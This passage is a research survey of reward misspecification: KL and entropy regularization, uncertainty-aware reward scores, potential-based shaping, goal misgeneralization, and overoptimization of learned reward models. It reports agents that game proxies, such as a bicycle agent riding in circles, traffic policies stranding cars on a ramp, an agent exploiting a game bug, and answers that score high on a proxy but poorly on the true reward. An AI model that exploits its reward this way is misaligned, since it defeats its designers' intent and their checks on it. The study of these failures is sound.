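*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) had already proved a similar result for a broad class of penalties. It also showed that the policy found with the penalty is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for a particular worst-case reward. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) proved the converse, that planning against a set of possible rewards always amounts to ordinary planning with some penalty on the policy.

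More protection again means less reward if the proxy is right. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example with two actions, worth 1.1 and 0.8, and a starting policy that chooses each half the time. With λ = 0.1, the best policy chooses the better action 95% of the time and guarantees a reward of at least 1.04 under any error within the budget. With λ = 1, the budget covers much larger errors, but the best policy chooses the better action only 57% of the time and guarantees only 0.96.

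If actual errors exceed the budget, so that E[exp(Δ/λ)] equals some larger number C, the same inequality shows that the guarantee falls by λ × ln C. This allows a rough comparison of coarse and rich rewards. Let λ = 0.1, and suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers are worthless exploits that a pass-or-fail check gives 1 point. The guarantee then falls by 0.54 points. For a reward model with normally distributed errors, it falls by only 0.05 if their standard deviation is 0.1, but by 0.8 if it is 0.4. Whether the rich reward is safer than the check therefore depends on the size of its errors.

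The guarantee fails when errors are heavy-tailed, because E[exp(Δ/λ)] is then infinite for every λ. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' result that a policy can exploit such errors while barely changing from its starting point.

### Policies with several ways to succeed

Robot researchers often use a related method called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads probability across actions. With a finite set of actions, this produces the same policy as a KL penalty for departing from uniformly random choice. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that the method protects against some errors in the reward and some changes in the environment.

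To get a policy that does well on a reward r in many environments, the result for changed environments requires the designer to train on a pessimistic version of r, which is the logarithm of r plus a term for how unpredictable the environment is. With the logarithm, a fall from 10 points to 1 cancels a rise from 10 to 100, so the policy has more reason to avoid bad outcomes. The logarithm changes the reward's shape but doesn't make it coarser, because it keeps every level of the original reward. The term for unpredictability is hard to calculate unless the environment is equally random everywhere.

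Eysenbach and Levine tested the method on simulated robots. After an arm had learned to push a puck to a goal, they placed an obstacle in the way. The policy from ordinary training always used the same route, so it almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, and some still worked. In another test, 20 steps into the episode, the researchers moved the puck. Only the policy trained with the largest entropy bonus coped with large movements.

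They also trained an arm to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the most damaging way to move the hole. Both methods succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and neither policy succeeded at larger distances.

These experiments compare training methods on the same tasks, so the improvement came from the entropy bonus, not from a simpler description of the task. They are good evidence that variety in behaviour helps policies handle moderate physical changes. The evidence on reward errors is weaker. On four standard control tasks, both methods earned high ordinary reward, but only the maximum-entropy policy scored well under the worst-case reward. That worst case was the original reward minus the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action, which on average is exactly what maximum-entropy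 training maximizes. The test therefore confirms the theorem but doesn't show that the method withstands the mistakes a real reward model makes.

A single fixed reward can in principle encode any amount of caution. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proved that for any collection of possible rewards, there is one reward for which maximum-entropy training produces the policy with the best worst-case performance. That reward is the logarithm of the policy's action probabilities. But the designer must solve the robust problem before writing the reward down, and the result may be far from a simple objective because it may need a separate value for every action in every state.

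### A cautious score for an uncertain reward

A KL penalty treats answers alike if they are equally likely under the starting model, even if the reward model has seen many examples of one and none of another. A distributional reward model can capture this difference because it gives each answer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derived a cautious score from such a model in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

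Let p be the model's distribution for one answer's reward. An adversary may replace p with any distribution Q, but pays τ points for each nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The cautious score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

cautious score = min over Q of (average reward under Q + τ × KL(Q, p)) = −τ × ln E[exp(−reward/τ)]

where E is now the average under p. If p is a normal distribution, the adversary's best move is to lower the mean by variance/τ and leave the spread unchanged. This costs variance/(2τ), so half of the reduction remains:

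cautious score = mean − variance / (2τ)

A small τ penalizes the adversary's changes only lightly, which makes the score more cautious. Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the strength of the KL penalty on the policy for simplicity, but note that the two can differ.

Suppose a rich reward model assigns one answer a reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a coarse check, converted to the same scale, assigns another answer 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With τ = 1, the penalty for uncertainty is half the variance, so the first answer scores 2.0 − 2.25/2 = 0.875 and the second scores 1.0 − 0.04/2 = 0.98. The cautious choice is therefore the second answer, even though its estimated reward is half as large. Small changes to these numbers can reverse the ranking.

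| Case | Rich reward's answer | Coarse reward's answer | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, τ = 1 | 0.875 | 0.98 | Coarse |
| Rich reward's deviation falls to 1.4 | 1.02 | 0.98 | Rich |
| Coarse reward's deviation rises to 0.6 | 0.875 | 0.82 | Rich |
| τ rises to 2 | 1.44 | 0.99 | Rich |
| τ falls to 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.96 | Coarse |

The formula contains the mean, the variance and τ, but not the number of reward levels. A coarse reward scores well under it only if people have good reason to believe its errors are small.

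An ordinary reward model trained on comparisons doesn't estimate its own uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues add that either-or labels make such an estimate less reliable, because they don't record how close each choice was. Developers can estimate the variance from several reward models, but with five models that estimate is typically off by about 71%.

The normal distribution also poorly describes a check that is usually right and occasionally badly wrong. Suppose an answer that passes is worth 1 point with probability 95% and −5 points with probability 5%. With τ = 1, the formula for normal distributions gives −0.16, but the exact cautious score is −2.05. The approximation can also be too low. Hahami and colleagues show that when τ is small, it can fall below the lowest reward any of the models gave.

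Hahami and colleagues show that uncertainty can also count in an answer's favor. A derivation that averages over the uncertainty, with no adversary, adds variance/(2τ) instead of subtracting it. They recommend subtracting it because training tends to favor answers that the reward overrates. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest argument for this caution: if one of two actions has a slightly higher estimated reward but far greater uncertainty, it makes sense to choose the other.

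### Where simplicity does help

The best argument for simplicity in this literature concerns how far ahead an agent plans. Planners commonly multiply a reward k steps in the future by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The effective planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a γ of 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps and 0.99 to 100. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues found that an agent with an estimated model of the world can do better by planning less far ahead than its true objective requires (*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, 2015).

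The reason is overfitting. With γ = 0 and no ties, only one policy can be optimal for a given reward, because the agent takes the largest immediate reward in each state. Jiang and colleagues proved that as γ rises, the set of policies that could be optimal in some world never shrinks and eventually includes almost all policies. For 10 states and two actions, the set grows from one policy to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible. With more policies to choose from, the agent is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

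Their upper bound on the lost reward therefore combines the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which falls as the horizon lengthens, with the loss from model error, which grows. Lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the model-error part by at least 100. That part shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data, so offsetting the increase takes at least 10,000 times as much data. In tests on randomly generated worlds, a medium horizon usually did best, and the best horizon grew as the agent got more data.

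The simpler objective does protect the agent, but only against errors in its model of the world. If that model is accurate, a shorter horizon can only reduce reward. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study how large this loss can be. The protection also comes from limiting how far ahead the agent looks, not from giving its reward fewer levels. A pass-or-fail reward given only at the end of a long task may need a longer horizon than a detailed reward given at every step.

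An agent can also use measured uncertainty to decide where to simplify, instead of simplifying uniformly. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that estimates its model's accumulated error around each state and plans further ahead where the error is small. The agent learned significantly more efficiently than methods that did not adjust planning this way.

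Robust training can also work with very detailed rewards. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) builds on a method that rewards a language model for every token, or word fragment, it writes. The paper's version divides each answer into at most eight passages and gives more weight to those on which the model is doing worst. Adding this weighting raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and by up to 2.7 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench.

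On coding tests, the version that gained 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench lost 2.4 on HumanEval, and plain imitation of example answers matched its LiveCodeBench score. The weighting protects against difficult passages and unfamiliar prompts, but not against errors in the reward itself. Still, the study shows that worst-case training doesn't require a coarse reward.

### When the real shift is outside the set

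Nilim and El Ghaoui guarantee their policies only against changes "within given sets". The real world may fall outside a set that is too small, while a set that is too large makes the policy give up reward to guard against events that will never happen. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that separate ranges for each probability describe statistical uncertainty poorly and can produce very conservative policies.

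A set can also exclude events nobody has seen. Suppose the courier's ferry ran on all 100 recorded days. The estimated chance of a cancellation is then zero, so any distribution that allows one has an infinite KL divergence from the estimate, and Iyengar's set excludes it. Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe a set that measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the observed frequencies to the possible truth. With the same limit, this set allows cancellations up to 1.9% of the time, but a plan based on either set would not prepare the courier for a month-long strike.

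Protection against one kind of change may also do nothing for another. A KL penalty covers reward errors within its budget, but guarantees nothing if customers' standards change by more than that. A distributional reward model can accurately estimate the uncertainty in every quality it measures and still omit one that matters. Barla and colleagues prove that, with finitely many prompts and answers, their cautious training method performs comparably to any policy that the preference data cover well. This guarantee is little help in finding the best answers if they are rare in the data.

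Worst-case planning can steer a system towards risks that its designers forgot. The courier chose the ferry because the records made the road look uncertain and the ferry look safe. Similarly, if developers assign a standard deviation of 1.5 to a reward model's scores and zero to a unit test's results, a cautious system will favour answers that pass the test, even if nobody has checked how often wrong programs pass it.

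## Simulated agents given sparse, shaped and learned rewards

Robust control's guarantees cover only the changes that designers list. In simulations, researchers can test a reward against other changes too. They know the true reward, can train an agent on a different one, and can then move the food, swap the colours or make the agent more capable. In these experiments, a sparse reward often described the task most faithfully, but it can be very hard to learn from, and even a correct one didn't ensure that the agent learned the right goal.

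### The cost of waiting for a reward

An agent can't learn from a sparse reward until it reaches that reward by chance. Suppose a lock with two buttons opens after 30 correct presses in a row, and any wrong press ends the attempt. An agent that presses at random opens it about once in a billion attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, the first success takes 12 days on average, and all earlier attempts score zero. If each correct press earned a point, an agent that remembered its mistakes would open the lock after at most 30 failures, because each failure reveals one more correct press. Developers of language models face a similar choice between scoring only the final answer and scoring each step.

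A shaped reward gives an agent extra points for progress towards finishing a task, but the agent can sometimes earn more by collecting those points than by finishing. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning points on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

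*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row followed by a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step, except the step into the goal, which earns 100. The designer then adds 3 points for each step forward that doesn't reach the goal.

| Behaviour | Original reward | Plus 3 for each step forward | Plus 3 forward, minus 3 back |
|---|---|---|---|
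| Ride from the first position straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ride one step back, then one step forward again | −2 | +1 | −2 |

If an agent earns points for moving toward the goal but loses none for moving away, it gains a point from every detour. An agent that values future rewards as much as present ones then does best by never reaching the goal. Subtracting the points when the agent moves away penalizes detours as much as the original reward did, and the agent still gets immediate feedback.

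### Shaping with a guarantee

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. At every step, the agent receives the original reward plus

bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. This bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to s_T:

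(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the run ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. If it never ends, γ^T shrinks the first term towards zero, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

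In the bicycle example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1. The goal has a potential of 9 instead of zero, which is harmless because every completed ride ends there.

The cancellation doesn't depend on how the world responds to the agent's actions. If the road ices over, the shaped and original rewards still have the same optimal policies for the icy road. Designers can therefore make a reward much more detailed this way without making its goal less robust. Ng and colleagues also showed that other added rewards can make a suboptimal policy look optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

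Potential-based shaping preserves any mistakes in the original reward, and the theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning. The ideal potential is the highest total reward the agent can still earn from each state, because the agent then needs to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew those totals would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate. For a grid in which moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues tried the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total penalty for the remaining steps.

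### How experts shape rewards in practice

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. It also studied the consequences in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true reward is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten. It can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

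Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the true task. They then changed one of the algorithm's settings, the discount factor, and ranked the rewards again. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, a reward that beat another at 0.99 had about a 53.5% chance of beating it at 0.8.

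One reward gave 0.1 points when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 avoided hunger on about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps, compared with about 13,000 for agents with a discount factor of 0.99. A shaped reward's success may therefore depend on the particular learner its designer used.

Some of the best rewards were the coarsest. With a discount factor of 0.99, the top reward of the 5,196 gave 0.5 points when the agent wasn't hungry and −0.05 when it was, the same distinction the true reward makes. In a separate comparison of four algorithms on 107 rewards written by experts, the true reward came first for two of the algorithms. But with a discount factor of 0.5, which corresponds to planning about two steps ahead, the best reward also took thirst into account. Shaping probably helps most when an agent doesn't plan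 far enough ahead to account for the benefit of drinking.

The 30 experts had research experience or advanced training, and most were PhD students. They had an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm. Every available algorithm could learn from the true reward, yet 97% of them designed a shaped reward. On the same task, 83% of the final rewards had the right optimal policy when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when the corners were opposite.

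One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both, so an agent beside the water earns 0.5 points a step by staying there. Walking to food three steps away is worthwhile, because the agent has a 73% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty again. At nine steps the chance falls to 39%, and the best policy under this reward is to stay by the water and go hungry.

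A potential-based bonus would have avoided this mistake, because the agent would have earned points for quenching its thirst and lost them when the thirst returned. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts judged how good each state was in itself, while only about 30% considered how rewards add up over time.

Among 22 experts who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had tried another reward that did substantially better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose test of overfitting, since a better result with one algorithm is enough to count. The study also covers only one small world, although experts should have found the task there easy.

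### More capable agents and faulty rewards

A reward can also stop working because the agent improves. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards for simulations of road traffic, the response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment, and for the video game Riverraid. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy, varying parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward each policy earned.

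Larger policies earned less true reward under five of the nine proxies. In four of these cases the fall was sudden, because the larger policies behaved in qualitatively different ways. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy measured average speed. Small policies merged their cars onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

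The proxies that failed were detailed, continuous scores, so what they measured mattered more than how many levels they had. Four proxies covered the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these led larger policies to do worse. The other five measured something different from the true reward or covered only part of it, and four of them failed. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, but they fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theoretical result that leaving out something people value can leave them much worse off.

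Optimizing a flawed proxy reward didn't always lower the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive and penalized shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger policies usually scored higher on both rewards, because a plane that survives passes more checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

Whether the proxy failed in the insulin simulation depends on the choice of true reward. The proxy measured medical risk, and Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the cost of treatment. Larger policies reduced the risk further, but the extra insulin they used cost more than they saved on emergency visits. At the assumed prices of $1,350 a visit and $0.32 a unit, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units of insulin. Many patients would presumably still prefer the larger policies.

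Checking whether a proxy correlates with the true reward would have missed most of these failures, because the correlation was negative only in the highway merge environment with the speed proxy. Pan and colleagues also tested three detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each detector did badly on at least one task, where it had less than a 60% chance of rating a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, compared with 50% for guessing.

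### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The agents in the traffic simulation did what the reward encouraged, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that did something else. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. This reward was sparse and correct. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

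"Get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favor either goal. In such cases, training tends to produce whichever goal the network learns more easily. A coarse reward can be consistent with many different goals because it distinguishes only success from failure.

More detailed scoring wouldn't have solved this problem. Because the coin was always at the end of the level, points for approaching it would also have rewarded approaching the end. A penalty for running past the coin would have changed nothing, because the agent never had a chance to do that in training. The agent needed training levels where the coin was somewhere other than the end.

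When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent's behaviour improved greatly, and more random placement helped further. The game already varied the obstacles and enemies between levels, but those variations left the coin at the end of the level.

In another game, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. The researchers then gradually enlarged the region around that corner where the cheese could appear. The agent did better as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A little variety therefore helped greatly in the previous game but not in this one.

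Sometimes the training reward doesn't specify which goal the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, and the agent couldn't have learned that from the training levels.

Sparse rewards can also make an agent more likely to learn the wrong goal. In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, before opening the last chests the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. One possible reason is that the agent finds keys more often than it earns points,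 which makes "collect keys" easier to learn.

The training algorithm also produces a critic, a network that estimates how much reward the agent will earn from each state. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent reached it in 114 trials and ran through it every time, leaving the place its critic rated highest. Training had therefore given the agent and its critic different goals, both of them wrong.

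### Learned rewards in new surroundings

Varied training is much less useful if the reward gives the wrong scores in new situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot whose reward depends on the type of terrain, which a classifier identifies. The designer didn't anticipate lava, so when the robot reaches some, the classifier's output and the reward are both meaningless, and the robot may drive into it.

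Learned rewards are prone to the same failure. McKinney and colleagues studied a grid with two rooms, in which the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The policy that generated the behaviour for comparison rarely visited the outer room, so the data barely constrained the reward model's scores there. Some reward models scored places in the outer room higher than anywhere in the inner room. Some new policies trained on these rewards did much better than the original policy, but almost as many earned close to nothing.

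Accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't always reveal such faults. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons were about as accurate on new comparisons as on the training data, but policies trained with them did very badly by the true reward. The reward models also gave these policies higher scores than policies trained on the true reward, so the fault lay in the reward models, not in a failure to optimize them.

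A reward model can also learn the wrong rule and still train a good policy. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) used a grid in which the agent earns 1 point for covering a goal block. The reward model appeared to have learned to give 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if none was. This rule matches the true reward in training because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. When the researchers removed the goal, the model gave a score close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal.

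Michaud and colleagues then put goals in two corners at once. When the agent reached one goal, the other stayed visible, and the model gave a reward of about 0 instead of 1. A policy trained on this model still did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward. The model gave slightly negative rewards for all other positions, so reaching a goal was still the best option. A large error in a learned reward needn't matter if the reward still favours the right behaviour. The researchers note that the same model would fail completely in a world with an object that made all the goals disappear.

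They also trained reward models for two Atari games. In Seaquest, the model relied mainly on the score shown on the screen. Removing the display made its output much noisier, and policies trained on it earned 540 points instead of 712. But the scores of policies trained on the true reward fell even further, from 1,746 to 934, so the drop isn't good evidence that the learned reward transferred badly. The larger problem was that the learned reward produced much weaker policies than the true reward, with or without the display. The reward models learned from the exact reward, which should be easier than learning from people's choices.

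### When actions have new effects

Potential-based shaping helps explain why some learned rewards fail when the rules of the world change. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, but many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, including the true reward with any potential-based bonus added. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies every change to a reward that preserves its optimal policies. It also gives a framework to explain why data from several tasks can reduce the ambiguity about the true reward.

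These rewards all have the same best policy in the original environment, but the choice among them can matter a great deal in other environments. For example, a learned reward might give a robot 3 points for pressing "forward", −3 for pressing "back", and 100 for reaching the goal. As long as each button moves the robot one step in the expected direction, the points for pressing buttons are a potential-based bonus and don't change the best policy. If a technician swaps the wires, the robot earns 3 points for every step away from the goal, while a reward that depended only on reaching the goal would still be correct.

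Fu and colleagues used this idea in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward by training a network to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's. McKinney and colleagues describe the method as learning rewards that depend only on the state, to separate them from the environment's dynamics (how actions change the state). Fu and colleagues tested how well such rewards transferred to new agents and environments.

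A reward that depends only on states can't count the effort or fuel an action uses unless the state records it. It also isn't guaranteed to transfer. In Booth and colleagues' grid world, every reward depended only on hunger and thirst, but more than half of the experts' rewards failed when the food was far from the water. Giving points for each step spent in a promising state can rely on an assumption about how far away the next promising state is.

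### Adding reasons and intent

A comparison records which behaviour someone preferred, but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up a large box. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model that learns "red" fits the data as well as one that learns "large". CoinRun has the same ambiguity, but here it affects the reward model.

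The ReCouPLe method adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents behaviour. ReCouPLe then splits each behaviour's score into a part along that direction and a remainder. It trains the first part to explain the person's choice and, in one version, penalizes any difference between the two behaviours' remainders.

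For example, the preferred behaviour might score 3 for size and 2 for colour, and the alternative 1 for size and 0 for colour. An ordinary reward model counts the combined 4-point lead. ReCouPLe counts only the 2-point lead for size as an explanation for the preference, and applies a penalty of 4, the square of the lead for colour. Training therefore tends to remove the difference in colour scores.

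Hwang and colleagues tested this version in two simulated tasks with a larger and a smaller cube. In training, the larger cube's colour was fixed within each task but differed between the two. They then swapped the cubes' colours and measured how often each reward model scored the preferred behaviour higher.

| Task after the colour swap | Trained on one task | Trained on two tasks | Two tasks, with reasons |
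|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 54% | 60% | 82% |
| Placing a cube | 83% | 82% | 94% |
| Picking up a cube, from images | 17% | 17% | 71% |
| Pushing a cube, from images | 61% | 67% | 99% |

Before the swap, all these models were right at least 83% of the time. The score of 17% is much worse than guessing, because the models had learned to follow colour.

More varied training also reduced the problem. Training on four tasks without reasons raised accuracy at picking up a cube to 71%, and adding reasons raised it only to 77%. On one of the four tasks, pulling a cube, reasons lowered accuracy from 91% to 86%. Reasons helped far more with images, where accuracy at picking up a cube rose from 53% to 96%.

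Reasons also helped a little on a task that was absent from the training data. Accuracy on moving an object to a target with no wall in the way rose from 55% to 66%. Not every comparison needs a reason. In the two-task test of picking up a cube, accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons.

A program generated both the choices and the reasons in these experiments, so the reasons were unusually reliable. Real people may leave out what mattered to them or give a reason that played no part in their choice. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

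*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) instead keeps the learned reward fixed and changes how a robot interprets new objects. A language model compares a person's demonstrations with other behaviour and infers an intent, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later sees modelling clay, the model checks whether the clay fits that intent. If it does, the reward function scores the clay as if it were a paintbrush from the training data. Otherwise, it scores the clay as an irrelevant object. Matching objects by appearance might pair the paintbrush with a scrubber, and matching them by name might pair it with a toothbrush.

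Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects, measuring how often the reward correctly predicted which of two robot movements a person would prefer. GIFT did 7% better than the next best method on the two simpler tasks and 20% better on the two harder ones. One of the alternatives used the same language model without the inferred intent, so the model's general knowledge alone doesn't explain the gain. GIFT also worked on a physical robot arm for two of the tasks.

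The robot received text descriptions of the objects, which would be noisier if they came from a camera. The method also doesn't abstain when the intent is unclear. Amin and colleagues show that the error from substituting one object for another is limited by how dissimilar the two are, if the reward changes smoothly with measured similarity. But the language model gives only yes-or-no judgements, and a yes counts as perfect similarity. If it wrongly matches a toothbrush to a paintbrush, the smoothness assumption fails and the limit no longer applies.

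Both methods make rewards more robust by adding information about what people meant. A finer score for the red box, or a more precise measure of its colour, would not have helped the robot learn that size was what mattered.

### What small worlds leave out

Most of these researchers designed their tests to expose a particular weakness. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in one place during training because they expected the agent to learn to go to that place instead of to the coin. We can't infer from these results how often agents learn wrong goals in training that isn't designed to cause this.

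The true rewards were also much simpler than most human goals. In HalfCheetah, the simulated running task that McKinney and colleagues used, the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the quantities the reward model receives. In Booth and colleagues' grid world, everyone knew exactly what counted as success. A designer who can't define success has nothing reliable to compare the proxy with, and so can't run the same test.

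Most of the agents also started with no knowledge of the world. The CoinRun agent had no prior information that people might value coins more than walls, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want before it receives any reward. That knowledge could help it interpret an ambiguous reward as intended, but it could also help it find exploits that a simpler agent would miss. McKinney and colleagues warn that the design choices that helped in their small experiments may not solve the problem at a larger scale.

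## Language models trained against learned reward models

No program can compute the true reward for an essay, as one can for a simulated game, and paying people to rate answers throughout training is expensive. To study overoptimization in language models, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of human raters, and later researchers have copied this design.

### A stand-in for human judgement

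The large "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores counted as the true reward. A language model wrote pairs of answers to varied instructions, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized answers against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

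They did this in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence between the kept answers and ordinary ones is

KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers therefore costs 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000, the largest number they tried, costs about 10.

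One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" scored highest on a small proxy, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the highest-scoring answer described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the highest-scoring answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

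The gold model thus rated the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures how far a learned reward departs from the gold model that labeled its training data, but not how well those labels reflect what people want.

### Where the true reward peaks

A single riddle gives an erratic picture, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The curves that fitted best were

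best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the reward model and its data. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

The gain peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b × ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b × e^(a/b − 1).

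Suppose that a is 1 and b is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. These numbers are only illustrative.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Answers drawn per prompt | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | About 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | About 147 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 4 | About 24 million | 0 |

The best of 6 answers would serve users as well as the best of 22,000, although the latter has a much higher proxy score.

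If a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 0.90 at a KL divergence of 20 nats and returns to zero at 148. Reinforcement learning generally needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. The methods look more alike if one plots the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

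The two coefficients roughly correspond to different kinds of error. Random noise lowers a but can't make the curve turn down. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn, and therefore b, mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better. If they are right, b roughly measures how much policy-induced shift damages a reward model.

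### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were more robust. In reinforcement learning, a stayed about the same at every size, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Even a small fall in b has a large effect. In the example above, reducing b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55.

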